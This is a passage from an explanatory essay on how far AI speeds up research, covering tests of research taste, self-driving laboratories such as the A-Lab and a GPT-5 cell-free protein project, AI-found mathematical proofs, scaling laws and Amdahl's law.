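Anthropic notes that the comparison is unfair because it chose moments at which the person had gone wrong. A researcher who picks a good next step nine times out of ten would usually look worse in this sample than a model that does so six times out of ten, because the sample includes only the researcher's mistakes. Given this selection, 51% is a rather poor result. The rise to 64% is more informative because all the models were tested on the same moments, although the judge was also a Claude model and may favour answers that resemble its own.

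### Predicting results before running them

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. The models predicted each score from the task, the description of the experiment and the earlier results in the same run.

Errors were measured relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.61, and guessing the best score so far gives 0.56. Even the best possible prediction would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. The best models' error is about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21. It has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year, and if the fitted trend continues, models will not close 90% of the gap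 between those two figures until October 2030.

The compute multiplier rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, so better foresight is unlikely to be the main cause. The models have probably become better at using experimental results. Chan and colleagues report cases where AI beat experts at predicting which ideas would work, but this doesn't contradict the explanation, because predicting whether an idea will help is easier than predicting how much.

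Predicting results accurately would be more useful in biology, where an experiment can take weeks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The estimates are scored against 21 results supplied by seven academics. These results are unpublished, so the model can't have read them. With only 21 results, the test can detect only large differences between models.

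### Choosing between projects

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to work on, so it does not test the separate skill of choosing one. The evidence that AI systems have that skill is much weaker.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell better proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that the raters felt confident about and scored at least two points apart. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

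Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, which makes it hard to rank the models. But a model with the judgement of an experienced researcher should have scored clearly above that range.

The best models beat experts on TasteVal but barely beat chance on TASTE. These results may not conflict, because the tests use different standards. TasteVal compares models' answers with whether an experiment actually improved the score, while TASTE compares them with experts' preferences. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of projects in TASTE to see which turned out better, so when a model disagrees with the experts, the model could be right. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and Baig and colleagues put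 agreement between researchers at only 53% before the discussions and the filtering for confidence.

Effort may also explain some of the difference. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable seemed to use very few tokens and had no web search. In a TasteVal run, a model has dozens of hours and about two dozen experiments to find out that its first idea was wrong. Models also did better on some TASTE comparisons than on others. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Some evidence suggests that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how closely each one stuck to it.

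Even so, the expert labels are probably not the whole explanation, because other tests of project choice have found similar weaknesses. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two published project ideas had gathered citations faster. This is an actual outcome, though a crude one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting it, but those models are now a year old. More recently, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most likely, models have become very good at pursuing a given goal with frequent feedback, but nobody has yet shown that they are good at choosing the goal. Carrying out a random sample of the TASTE projects would be expensive,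 but it would settle whether the models or the experts were right.

### Low-hanging apples and new ideas

Progress on a fixed problem can come from adjusting what already exists or from a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published parts.
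- Modified: at least one published part with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments within the most successful runs. Most submissions with a multiplier above 0.5 were new combinations rather than tuning, and modified parts, which had been very rare, became more common from GPT-5.6 Sol onwards.

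The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to succeed, in which case the test is weak evidence about whether models can have new ideas. Hall and Myers mention how quickly AI is solving very hard open problems in mathematics, so it seems unlikely that AI is generally unable to produce new ideas.

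*An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improvements to apples on a tree. Shallow optimisation, such as tuning settings, can reach the low apples, but the high ones require deep new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn cite the model for the claim that research can keep accelerating by itself only if AI also supplies new ideas.

For example, suppose the easy improvements would together double algorithmic efficiency, and people would need two years to make them all. Agents might do it in two months. Efficiency would rise very fast for those two months and then stall, because adding more agents wouldn't help once the easy improvements were gone. After that, the pace would depend on how often people had new ideas. Each idea might open up more easy improvements, which agents would also make quickly, so progress would come in bursts. If TasteVal's trend reflects only agents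 making easy improvements faster, it should slow down as those improvements run out.

Anthropic argues that Claude would still greatly accelerate AI research even if it never developed good taste in choosing research directions. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Anthropic expects people to direct far more work than before, because they could spend most of their time choosing directions. The argument is weaker if computing power stops growing. Every larger model brings new problems to fix, so part of the supply of easy improvements has come from adding chips. With a fixed number of chips, agents could run out of easy improvements much sooner than the history of the field suggests.

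## How AI systems run physical laboratories

Experiments in chemistry and biology, unlike those in code, need a person or machine to weigh powders, move plates of samples and clear jams. Self-driving laboratories use robots for most of this work. These laboratories matter for AI progress mainly because better chips and robots depend on physical experiments.

### The parts of a self-driving laboratory

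The planner decides what to try next. It is often a statistical optimiser, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists Bayesian optimisation among the common choices. This method fits a model to the results so far. For every untried recipe x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One popular rule picks the recipe with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets how strongly the planner favours the unknown. Suppose recipe A has a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 2, and recipe B has 55%, give or take 10. With κ = 1 the totals are 62 and 65, so the planner tries B. If B turns out to yield only 48%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the planner chooses again.

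A language model can also be the planner. Its training data includes some published chemistry, so it has information to draw on before the first experiment. It can also suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, whereas an optimiser searches only the options it was given. However, its confidence in a suggestion doesn't come from an explicit calculation like the one above.

The plan then has to become machine instructions that specify which liquid goes into which well, how much, in what order and at what temperature. In most laboratories, people write these procedures in advance and the planner only fills in the quantities. Some newer systems write the instructions themselves. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes one from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goal into commands for a robotic workstation and checks them for errors, though an expert still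 has to supervise it.

After the robots run an experiment, software has to interpret the result. This is easy if the product glows and the instrument only measures brightness, but much harder if the product is a powder containing several kinds of crystal, as the dispute over the A-Lab shows.

### Adam and Coscientist

*Embodied Science Agents* (2026) traces automated experimental loops to the 1970s and 1980s, when chemists used a simple search procedure to tune reaction conditions. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, went further by forming hypotheses. Its logical model of yeast metabolism included enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. It tested 20 hypotheses, and the evidence supported 12. Technicians supplied materials and removed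 waste, and the researchers confirmed some of its conclusions with their own experiments.

Coscientist, from 2023, used a general model, GPT-4, instead of a specialised one. GPT-4 searched the internet and the equipment's documentation, wrote code and ran it on laboratory machines. People still carried the plates between machines. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that its tasks included palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon-containing molecules. Coscientist showed that a language model could operate a laboratory, but not that it could discover anything there, because these reactions were already well known.

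### One loop in the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave the lab 57 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. If none of these produced a sample that was more than half target compound, a second algorithm used the failures to plan new recipes.

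One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The loop went roughly like this:

1. The robots weigh the ingredients, mix them with ethanol for nine minutes and dry the slurry.
2. A furnace heats the sample and holds it at the chosen temperature for four hours.
3. Robots grind the cooled sample and take an eight-minute X-ray scan.
4. A neural network works out from the scan which crystals the powder contains. In this case, the ingredients tended to form iron phosphate and calcium phosphate on the way to the target. The last step from there releases only 8 meV per atom (a meV is a tiny unit of energy), so little drives the reaction forward.
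5. The planner looks for a route that avoids this pair. It finds one through a different compound, from which the last step releases 77 meV per atom.
6. The robots try the new recipe, and the yield rises by about 70%.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the current count, made 36 of the 57 targets. Most of these, 30, came from recipes based on published human research. A planner that learned from failures produced the other six and improved the yield of three more.

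People had chosen the targets and checked that the ingredients were available. During the run they loaded powders and containers, cleaned sample holders and dealt with equipment faults, and they analysed X-ray patterns that the software fitted badly. They also made two more targets by regrinding failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which the A-Lab's planner couldn't do.

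### Were the materials new?

The original article reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, or 43 with some human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 and concluded that none was new.

Leeman and colleagues objected mainly that the calculations behind the targets ignored disorder. The calculations put every element in its own fixed position in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and the disordered version may have been known for years. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind. They also found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable, and that some patterns fitted a mixture of known materials better than the supposed new one. To claim a new material, a chemist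 has to rule out such alternatives as well as show that the target fits.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Their manual reanalysis of the patterns, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

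So the critics were right about novelty. The two sides' claims about identification are harder to compare, because the corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues had treated many such cases as errors. The 36 successes are decent evidence that a robotic laboratory can make a compound on request, but they are weak evidence of how fast one can discover materials. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the automated analysis usually identifies the main component of a sample correctly. That may be enough for choosing the next recipe but well short of what a claim of discovery requires.

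### GPT-5 and cell-free proteins

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, ran the largest published test of a language model as a planner. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find a mixture that makes a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible through cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells by combining DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, sugars and other reagents.

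GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. A typical plate tested 78 mixtures four times each and used the remaining wells for controls and calibration. Software rejected any design that called for unavailable reagents or impossible volumes, so GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as needed. Robots filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each well glowed. The data went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

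| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Only what it had learned in training |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra reagents it had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, analysis software, the record holders' paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The same, with experts' criteria for grading its reasoning |

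The six rounds took six months. Smith and colleagues also give larger totals of 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures without explaining the difference. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had reported. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5's contribution to this improvement is less clear. Roughly half of the fall in cost per gram came from a higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture, which works out at about $1,280 per litre, down from $1,676. Going by the published reagent costs, about four fifths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. But the standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, and they are identical in all six leading mixtures, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them.

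It is also hard to tell what caused the higher yield. The biggest jump came in round 3, when several things changed at once, including the DNA and the lysate. Smith and colleagues compared their yield with the figure Jewett's laboratory had published, which came from a different batch of lysate. Running the old mixture with Ginkgo's lysate would have been a better comparison.

Before GPT-5 had seen the Stanford paper, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper precursors, a substitution that was central to the Stanford laboratory's own success. Several other reagents it proposed ended up in the best mixtures. Jewett, however, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Smith and colleagues did not run a statistical optimiser on the same problem, so nobody knows whether one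 would have done as well with 480 plates.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 converted units wrongly and filled the wells with little besides two sugars.

People chose the problem and wrote the robots' procedures. They prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents, bought new ones, and reformulated solutions that the machines dispensed badly. They also tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes, which produced the $422 figure. When the team tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in amounts visible on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) warns that the result covers one protein and one production system.

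### Laboratories that build their own procedures

Ginkgo's staff had written every robot procedure that GPT-5 used. A self-driving laboratory can usually run only the kinds of experiment its engineers have prepared, and setting up a new kind may take them a long time. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents do this engineering. They make a digital copy of the laboratory from images and documents, write the missing controls and robot movements, test them in simulation and refine them on the real equipment.

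The main demonstration was the synthesis of cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. The system developed the liquid handling, sealing, transfer and optical measurement steps for a 96-well experiment with 19 robotic stages and eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goals, resolved uncertainties and approved the plans.

This addresses an important limit, the work of reprogramming a laboratory. AI can speed up that work because it is cognitive, but it can't shorten the eight hours at 60 °C. Bai and colleagues have not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces engineering work and human intervention, so how much work it would save is unknown.

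### What sets the pace

An experiment takes at least as long as its reaction. Ginkgo's mixtures normally incubated for 20 hours. The A-Lab's furnace heats samples by 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C, then by 15 °C a minute. Reaching a target of 1,000 °C takes about three hours, and the furnace holds that temperature for another four, so a sample spends at least seven hours there before it starts to cool.

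Reaction time accounts for little of the six months at Ginkgo. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and design new experiments. Six rounds of one hour's planning and 20 hours' incubation add up to just over five days. The rest of the time went on other steps and delays, such as getting hundreds of plates through the machines, waiting for busy equipment, buying reagents and improving the lysate. Much of this could become faster.

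Breakdowns cause further delays. The A-Lab's stations had an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. If this means that a sample has a 3.9% chance of trouble at each of three stations, about one sample in nine will have a problem. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how the robots stop at night when a rack jams or a powder runs out, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

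Laboratories repeat experiments because measurements are noisy. In Ginkgo's first round, the standard deviation across identical wells on a plate was often more than 40% of the mean. After staff changed some of the stock solutions, it was typically 17%. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so this drop improved precision about as much as running (40/17)² ≈ 5.5 times as many wells. GPT-5 had pointed out the variation in its notes, and people did the manual testing that helped to reduce it.

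Equipment is also expensive and slow to install. The same Scientific American article mentions a $1 million system for studying the microbes in cattle, run by one engineer and one microbiologist, and a $47 million Ginkgo installation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A larger laboratory there, with 97 robots, should open by 2030. Renting is much cheaper for small jobs, with Ginkgo's remote service starting at $39 per run. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables cost more than staff in work on the scale of the GPT-5 project.

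### Throughput and delay

Adding robots raises a laboratory's throughput, the number of experiments it finishes per day, but doesn't shorten the delay between starting an experiment and getting its result. Adam could start over 1,000 yeast experiments a day, but each took up to five days. A second Adam would have doubled the number of experiments started per day without shortening that time.

Both matter when each round of experiments depends on the last. If a project needs k rounds of n experiments, the delay is d days and the laboratory can process R experiments a day, the project takes roughly

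k × (d + n/R) days,

leaving out the planning time. Take five rounds of 1,000 experiments with a delay of one day. At 100 experiments a day, the project takes 5 × (1 + 10) = 55 days. With ten times as many robots it takes 10 days, and with a hundred times as many it takes 5.5. No number of robots can bring it below five.

A laboratory can sometimes save time by running experiments in parallel. After a failure, the A-Lab's planner first tries a temperature 300 °C below the original, then goes up in steps of 100 °C until the recipe works or it is back at the original temperature. That can take four furnace runs in a row. Testing all four temperatures at once would take only as long as one run, but it would waste furnace space whenever one of the early temperatures worked. Parallel testing is only possible when the planner can list the options in advance. If an experiment depends on an idea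 that comes from an earlier result, it has to wait for that result.

Claims about speed often confuse running more experiments with finishing each one sooner. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Samples take just as long to bake there as in a chemist's furnace, so most of the speedup presumably comes from handling many samples at once, day and night. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week, but the cells don't respond to a drug any sooner.

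A project can save time by using more robots, shortening reactions, or running fewer rounds of experiments. A more intelligent planner helps most by reducing the number of rounds, and how much it could help is the subject of a well-known argument about biology.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. Amodei asked about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a field would achieve with far more intelligence but the same physical world to work in. He listed several factors that could limit progress, including the speed of cells and animals, missing data, the complexity of some systems,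 and human institutions such as the rules for clinical trials.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology greatly. He argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the field's progress, and that many of them are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. These discoveries often came from small teams, and the same scientists tend to make more than one, which suggests that skill matters more than resources. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Amodei thinks that many very capable AI systems working as researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He concludes that, once such AI exists, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

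Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific research, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than throughput, because they connect parts of biology that nobody had connected before. He thinks running more experiments of the same kind would produce only a slightly better drug.

An obvious objection is that drugs must be tested in people, whose bodies can't be made to respond faster. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and seven of those are clinical trials, doing everything else instantly would make the process only about 1.7 times faster, far short of tenfold. Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect an effect, and he points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which were approved in under a year. But in a pandemic, differences between vaccinated and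 unvaccinated people appear within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to last until some participants would have developed it without the drug, however well the drug works.

The CRISPR example also depends on hindsight. In the 1980s, those sequences were one of many unexplained observations, and a clever researcher would have had to pick them out from the rest. AI systems have so far done worst at this kind of choice.

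Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, worries that researchers may take the easy path of training AI on whatever data already exists. He told Scientific American that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, succeeded because of an unusually large and carefully curated dataset. Producing comparable data on human disease will first require many more physical experiments.

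Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though sequencing and screening had become vastly cheaper. Higher throughput alone clearly hadn't been enough to stop the decline. This fits Amodei's belief that good ideas are in short supply, but it also fits the view that human biology is too poorly understood, and too slow to test, for ideas to help much.

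The Ginkgo project supports Amodei on one point. If incubation and planning took five days out of six months, biology does not impose most of the delay in that kind of work, and better organisation and engineering could remove much of it. A tenfold speed-up therefore seems plausible for techniques that researchers can test in a dish, but much less so for treatments whose effects take years to appear, unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict those effects. Confirming that they do would itself require following patients for years.

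## How automated theory and automated experiments speed each other up

A dementia trial takes years because researchers can't speed up the changes in patients' health that they need to measure. Proving a theorem involves no such wait, and in 2026 AI systems got further in pure theory than in laboratory science.

### Automated mathematics by late 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines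 of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day.

A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In the model's algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model.

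These were part of a much larger wave. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The cost per result can be low. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate a computing cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result for a batch of 372 that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

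### Why proofs come quickly

When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker quickly accepts each step or reports an error, and the model can try again. Checking a proof requires no reagents or training runs, and the result isn't affected by the kind of noise that can make a useless change to a training program look good.

The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. This takes much less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider made this check for the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day and found the statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper.

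Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the October batch. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described the paper as impossible to read without AI help. Researchers can rely on a checked theorem immediately, but they can't reuse the idea behind it until a person or an AI system has worked out what it is.

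### Have the new theorems improved AI?

Nobody has reported that any of these theorems has made an AI system better. On 9 October, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which signal processing and many other kinds of software depend on. For n data points, the old method takes time proportional to n log n, and the new one takes roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. With a trillion data points, the new method saves less than a trillionth of the work, even if each step takes no longer than before.

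OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is no more useful in practice. Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a problem. Programmers whose methods relied on the Riemann hypothesis could already assume it was true, and a proof doesn't make their programs any faster.

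Aaronson expects some practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. AI research would benefit sooner from applying the same reasoning ability to questions that researchers now settle by experiment.

### Screening out candidates

The simplest way for theory to save experiments is to rule out candidates before anyone tests them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials, of which 10 would work. Testing them all takes 1,000 trials, or 100 for each success. Now suppose a theory passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. It lets through 8 good candidates and 99 bad ones, so the laboratory runs 107 trials and gets 8 successes. In general,

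trials per success = 1 + (bad candidates passed / good candidates passed),

which here is 1 + 99/8, or about 13. The price is the two good candidates that the theory threw away.

Because good candidates are rare, the number of trials needed per success depends mostly on how many bad ones the theory passes. If the theory passed all 10 good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, each success would take about 11 trials. If it passed only 80% of the good candidates but just 1% of the bad ones, each success would take about two.

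The saving also depends on researchers anticipating the theory's errors. For instance, the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets ignored disorder in crystals, and a more intelligent planner using them would have had the same problem.

### Scaling laws

Developers can extrapolate from small training runs because a model's loss, or prediction error, tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows:

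L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A describes how far above the floor the model starts, and α describes how quickly it approaches the floor. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

Suppose a team wants to choose between two recipes for a run of 10,000 units of compute. It tries both at three small sizes and fits a curve to each:

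| Compute | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Recipe B is worse at the two smallest sizes, so a team that tested only those and picked the better one would choose the wrong recipe. The curves show that B improves faster as size increases. The six small runs use 222 units of compute, while testing both recipes at full size would take 20,000, about 90 times as much.

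The prediction is sensitive to noise, though. If noise had raised A's third result from 2.49 to 2.50, the fitted curve would predict 2.28 at full size instead of 2.24. That shift is almost as large as the predicted gap between the recipes. A team can guard against this by testing more sizes and repeating runs, but doing so reduces the saving.

In the best-known success, from 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, none with more than about 16 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The curves implied that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. To check, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests.

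People found scaling laws by experiment, and developers still must measure the curve for each new recipe. A theory that explained why one recipe has a larger α than another could replace many of the small training runs used for those measurements. AI systems that are good at mathematics might help find such a theory, though no equation describes the text that a network learns from. Even a good curve predicts loss more directly than it predicts what a model can do.

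### Predictions and rewritten algorithms

Sometimes a calculation can replace a measurement. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) gives the example of X-ray crystallography, where working out the structure of one protein can take years and cost about $100,000. The AlphaFold database has 200 million predicted structures, free to use. Measuring them all at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, so without predictions, researchers would have no structure for most of these proteins.

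Even with a predicted structure, someone has to make a protein and test it in a living cell to learn what it does there. The prediction helps most in deciding which proteins are worth that effort.

Analysis can also improve an algorithm without any experiment. Suppose a program multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and then multiplies the result by a list of numbers, v. Computing (AB)v this way takes about a trillion multiplications, while computing A(Bv) takes only 200 million. The two are algebraically equal, so their results differ only by rounding, and nobody needs to train a model to check whether the change does harm. If a training program contained this kind of inefficiency, fixing it would leave more research compute for other experiments.

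Real programs rarely contain anything so obvious, and engineers can't tell how fast a program will run on a particular chip just by counting its operations, so they still time the new version. But that test takes minutes, while testing a change to what the model learns can take weeks.

### What theory gets from experiments

Experiments supply the data that theories are built on, such as the measured protein structures that AlphaFold learned from.

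Experiments also turn up anomalies, results that contradict the current theory. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounted for the difference. Without those measurements, Einstein would have had much less reason to trust general relativity over Newton's theory.

In the screening example, the laboratory now has results from 99 candidates that passed the theoretical screen but failed when tested. If studying these failures improves the theory enough to halve the share of bad candidates that pass the screen, the next batch of 1,000 needs only about 58 trials to find its 8 successes, or about 7 per success. The results of those trials can then improve the theory again.

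The laboratory tests only the candidates its theory selects, so it never finds the two good ones among the 893 rejects. Finding one by testing rejects at random would take hundreds of trials. But a laboratory that never runs such trials can become steadily more efficient at finding the kinds of material its theory already selects.

### Amdahl's law

How much a faster stage speeds up the whole project depends on how much time the stage took. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

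1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop remains.

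Now take a 100-day research project that spends half its time on theory and half on experiment:

| Change | Days of theory | Days of experiment | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Theory ten times faster | 5 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Both ten times faster | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Theory ten times faster and good enough to cut trials from 100 to 13 per success | 5 | about 7 | 8.6 |

The simple version of the law treats the amount of work in each stage as fixed, but in the last row, theory also reduces the number of trials. Faster theory alone saves little time here, but theory that also removes most of the trials saves nearly as much as making every stage ten times faster. This is the main reason to consider automated theory and automated experiments together. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the laboratory did no screening before and that the time its experiments take is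 proportional to their number. If all the trials run in parallel, removing most of them saves money but hardly any time.

Faster theory can also leave more hypotheses waiting to be tested. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its researchers think of ten. If AI helps them think of thirty, the backlog grows by twenty a month, and the laboratory makes discoveries no faster than before unless it gets better at choosing which ten to test.

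### More ideas than tests

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

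Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. A longer list of mediocre ideas would therefore count as a larger backlog. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which suggests that many of the extra ideas are variations on old ones.

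Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a tenth of that time verifying its outputs, and almost half spent more than a quarter. In mathematics, verification means reading a proof or running a checker. Gamble observes that in a wet laboratory, checking a prediction means running the experiment, so the AI has moved the work to a later stage without removing it.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combined 207,000 research sessions with an economic model to estimate how much more AI could speed up research. In its scenarios, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would multiply it by 15 or 16. The gains are much smaller in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work. Under Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold speedup implies that about 6% of the original work remains. These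 figures depend on the model's assumptions, and scientists are still far from using AI in this way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.
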